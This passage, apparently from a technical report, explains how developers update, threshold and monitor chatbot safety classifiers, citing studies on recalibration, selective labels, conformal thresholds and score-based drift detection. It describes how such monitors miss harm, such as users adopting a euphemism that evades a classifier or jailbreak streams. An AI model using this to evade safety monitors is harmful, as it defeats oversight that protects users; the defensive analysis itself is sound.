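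Having few events in the new data is a reason to prefer a smaller update, even when a model needs frequent correction. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) simulated updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant every quarter for six years. Each quarter supplied about 456 patients, of whom 60 died.

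| Quarterly strategy | Updates made | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 24 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope | 24 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed procedure | 12 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refit | 24 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

The AUROC changes slightly even when only the intercept is updated, because it is pooled across quarters with different intercepts. Refitting estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths and did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Refitting on two years of data each time lowered the Brier score to 0.113, as good as recalibration. The closed procedure did worse than simple recalibration on one quarter's data, so it reduces the risk of overfitting but doesn't remove it.

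The number of confirmed harms limits how precisely a developer can correct a safety classifier, however many harmless conversations reviewers have read. With 100 confirmed harms in a random sample, the developer can estimate the correction to the odds to within roughly 20%. With ten, the correct figure could be nearly twice the estimate or little more than half of it.

A refit needs far more labelled examples. A linear probe on the 4,096-dimensional activations of the guard model Llama Guard 3 has 4,096 weights. The closed procedure fails at that size because a refit with more weights than examples can fit the sample perfectly. A developer can still try the updates in the same order and compare them on labelled conversations held out from the fitting.

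### Adding real conversations to synthetic ones

Refitting a classifier can preserve what it learned from synthetic dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues further trained their probes for high-stakes conversations on samples from four of their outside datasets, which stood in for a product's own traffic. Half of each sample was high-stakes.

Adding 32 deployment samples was enough to improve the average AUROC. With more, the probes outperformed the best language model in the comparison, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. McKenzie and colleagues also trained probes on deployment samples alone, and these did worse than probes trained on both deployment and synthetic data. The gap was wide with few samples and narrowed with more, but synthetic data still helped at 256 deployment samples. Training on synthetic data first and then on deployment samples worked slightly better than mixing them from the start.

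This matches experience in medicine. Vergouwe and colleagues note that when the original sample was large compared with the new one, researchers do better to keep the original evidence about the inputs than to re-estimate every weight.

The experiment is good evidence that a little target data helps a lot, but that data is harder to collect than the experiment suggests. Of the 32 samples, 16 were high-stakes. If a harm occurred in 0.04% of conversations, as self-harm did in OpenAI's early sample, reviewers would have to read about 40,000 random conversations to find 16 cases, and 320,000 to find the 128 in the largest sample. High-stakes conversations, which McKenzie and colleagues define broadly, are presumably much more common.

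The added samples also came from the same datasets as the test data, so the result resembles internal validation of the updated probe. Because the samples were balanced, the probe would still need the correction for class priors.

More examples can't help if the evidence lies outside what the classifier reads. For example, one user of the mental health app Ash referred to self-harm in a code they had explained earlier, in messages the classifier didn't read. The remedy is to extend the classifier's input, in this case with earlier messages or notes about them.

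Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst (2016) found in *Improving prediction models with new markers* that methods for updating medical prediction models overfitted when they re-estimated many weights from a small sample. Pooling the new patients with the original ones, and statistically estimating the missing marker for the original patients, worked consistently well. A developer could likewise generate earlier messages for old synthetic dialogues, though it would again be unclear whether the generated history resembles a real one.

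### Learning only from flagged conversations

Reviewers' decisions on flagged conversations are the cheapest labels a company has, but retraining on them alone is risky. Nobody reviews the conversations the classifier failed to flag, so these labels never correct it for the harm it missed.

Reviewing only the highest-scoring messages can miss a large share of the harmful ones. *NaijaHate* (2024), which tested hate speech classifiers on representative Nigerian tweets, reports that reviewing the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would find 60% of the hateful ones, and reviewing the top 10% would find 76%. A company that reviewed the top 1% and retrained on the results would leave out the other 40% of hateful tweets, which are probably the ones that would improve its classifier most.

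*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proved that retraining a classifier only on labels for the cases it flags can leave its parameters as far from the correct values as their allowed range permits, even if the population never changes. In a version of the paper's example adapted to conversations, every conversation is harmful, but only a tenth contain a certain word. The classifier's only adjustable parameter is the weight it gives that word, and it flags only conversations that contain the word. Reviewers confirm that every flag is correct. Retraining on those labels pushes the weight to its maximum, while retraining on all conversations would push it to zero, since conversations without the word are just as harmful.

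Acting on a flag distorts the labels further. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that automatically blocking a suspicious purchase hides whether it was fraudulent. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated a similar problem in medicine. When doctors successfully treated patients whom a model had flagged, the model's measured AUROC fell, although its ability to predict had not changed. If a chatbot company labelled conversations by how they ended, a user calmed by a crisis message would count as a false alarm, and retraining on that label would teach the classifier not to flag similar conversations.

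The randomly chosen unflagged conversations that reviewers read for a validation study can correct this. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), which discusses the same problem for programs that filter their own candidate actions, adds that the audit rate must not depend on the score. Valdrighi and colleagues offer a partial substitute. Their method trains on the worst labels that the unread cases could plausibly have, which requires limits on how common positives are among those cases. In their lending simulations, it performed almost as well as training with every label. For a chatbot, the obvious source of those limits is a random audit.

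A developer can't fairly test an updated classifier on the conversations used to update it. When Vergouwe and colleagues refitted the prostate model on 100 men, its AUROC was 0.03 higher on those men than it would be on others. Measuring sensitivity to within ten percentage points takes about 60 confirmed harmful conversations. A developer who has only 60 can keep them all for the test by setting a new threshold from unlabelled traffic, whereas a refit could use up most of them.

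### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that produced few false alarms in one sample may produce more in the next. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied thresholds with a statistical guarantee against this. Their monitor scores a conversation after each turn and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. They set the threshold using whole conversations, so the guarantee already accounts for the additional chances of a false alarm in longer conversations.

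The simpler version, conformal risk control, works as follows. Take n harmless conversations, choose a tolerable false alarm rate ε, and use the most sensitive threshold at which the number of false alarms, k, satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 10,000 harmless conversations and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the developer can accept at most nine false alarms. With fewer than 999 conversations, no threshold qualifies, even one that produced no false alarms.

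This guarantee holds on average over the samples the developer might have drawn. For any one sample, the true false-alarm rate has a nearly one in two chance of exceeding 0.1%. A stricter version limits that chance. To be 95% confident of staying within the target, a developer using Schirmer and colleagues' bound could accept only three false alarms in 10,000, and the classifier would catch less harm.

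In tests on two sets of harmful and harmless exchanges, the monitors kept false alarms within the targets, but how many harmful exchanges they caught depended on the scores. They caught nearly all of them in the set where the scoring model had been trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in the other, where people tried to provoke an older chatbot and Llama Guard supplied the scores. The method can set a limit on missed harmful exchanges instead of false alarms, but that requires labelled harmful conversations, which are scarce.

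Both guarantees require calibration conversations that are exchangeable with the traffic, meaning that the two could have come from the same source in any order. If a threshold is set on harmless synthetic dialogues, its guarantee covers only more dialogues of that kind, not conversations with real users.

Even a threshold set on last month's traffic is no longer guaranteed to keep the same false positive rate when the mix of users changes. Kramár and colleagues' rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts and 6.71% of legitimate security questions. If security questions grew from 1% to 10% of harmless traffic, the overall false positive rate would rise from 0.76% to 1.3%, even if the rate for each kind of prompt stayed the same.

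### Detecting drift from scores

Labels arrive slowly, so developers look for warnings in the classifier's scores. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set from earlier traffic. For every possible score, the monitor calculates the share of recent messages at or below that score and the same share in the reference set. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two shares, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, exceeds a limit.

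Leong ran 800 tests on four classifiers. Each test began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 texts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, mixed-language text or known jailbreaks. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes, after about 40 messages on average with the shorter window. It eventually raised an alarm in the other 13.2% of runs too, but those didn't count as detections because it also raised one before the change or on a matching stream where nothing changed.

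These changes were very large, since traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful within one message. In a simulation of subtler changes, the new texts had to make up 20% of the stream before the monitor detected them in at least 80% of runs. Methods that add up small deviations over time could detect a 4% share after more than 900 messages.

Ordinary variety among harmless prompts also set off alarms. Leong mixed 3,768 harmless prompts from public sources, including chat, code and creative writing, to imitate production traffic. With the alarm threshold set on more uniform prompts, the share of unchanged streams that triggered an alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed prompts reduced that share to 2.6%.

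Leong tested only one classifier this way, after removing the prompts it scored above 0.5, which included 62% of the creative writing. The figures therefore give little idea of how often the monitor would raise a false alarm on a real product, but they do show that developers need real traffic to set up both the classifier and the monitor.

Leong also tried to correct the classifiers automatically after an alarm. The method reweights old labelled examples so that those resembling the new traffic count more. To find the weights, it trains a second classifier to tell old texts from new ones, much like a two-sample test. For three of the four safety classifiers, the second classifier separated the texts so completely that every old example received the same minimum weight. The program still ran and produced an answer, but with equal weights it did not adapt those classifiers to the new traffic.

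Compressing the texts' representations to 32 dimensions restored some variation in the weights. For Llama Guard 3, the answers that the method allowed included the true label for 88.5% of jailbreaks, up from 55.5%. This improvement is hard to interpret because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, and reweighting harmless examples can't teach a classifier what the new harm looks like.

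### Why an alarm is not a measure of accuracy

Scores can change without any change in accuracy. If a school term begins and users ask more homework questions, scores may fall overall while the classifier makes the same decisions on each kind of conversation as before. One of Leong's tests accidentally illustrates this. Harmful passages were placed inside long harmless texts, but the program cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so in two thirds of the examples the classifier received only harmless text. The monitor still raised alarms because the surrounding text was unfamiliar, and no one could have learned that from the scores.

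It is more dangerous for the monitor to miss a real failure. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and users adopt a euphemism that makes the classifier miss all of them. The largest gap between the old and new score distributions would grow by at most 0.001. In one of Leong's tests with 100-message windows, the alarm threshold was 0.292. A monitor would need about 1.8 million recent conversations for a gap of 0.001 to reach ordinary statistical significance, and with that many it would also flag many changes unrelated to harm.

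Like a two-sample test, a score monitor can't detect a change of policy. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites research showing that methods without labels can't detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes unless the inputs change too.

Reviewers' decisions on flagged conversations are more informative than scores, because they show changes in positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) tracks how many patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. The figure was about 19 in the model's first year and jumped to 136 in February 2021, after the hospital began using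 the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group it was still 22, so retraining the model because of the jump could have damaged a model that still worked for those patients. However, a rise in missed cases wouldn't show up in this count.

### Validating again

Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually unstated. They describe models that predicted kidney injury, built on US veterans' hospital records from 2003 and tested on patients up to 2012. AUROC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury became less common. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good results in tens of hospitals don't guarantee good results in another hospital, or in the same hospital later. They advise a local study before use, then continued monitoring and updating.

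The argument is stronger for a safety classifier, because a company can rewrite its policy, add file uploads or replace the chatbot in a single day. The company knows the date of each change, so it can schedule a new validation study without waiting for an alarm.

Changes among users have no known start date, and measuring their effect on accuracy requires labels. Reviewers might read 10,000 random unflagged conversations every month. If one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is harmful and that rate then doubles, the expected monthly count rises from one to two, and most months would look normal. Over a year, the totals would be about 12 and 24, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart.

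*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes the same trade-off for covid-19 models, where a short window of data follows changes quickly but contains too few cases. The researchers chose a window of the latest 2,000 patients. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a window of 2,000 random conversations would contain about two harmful ones.
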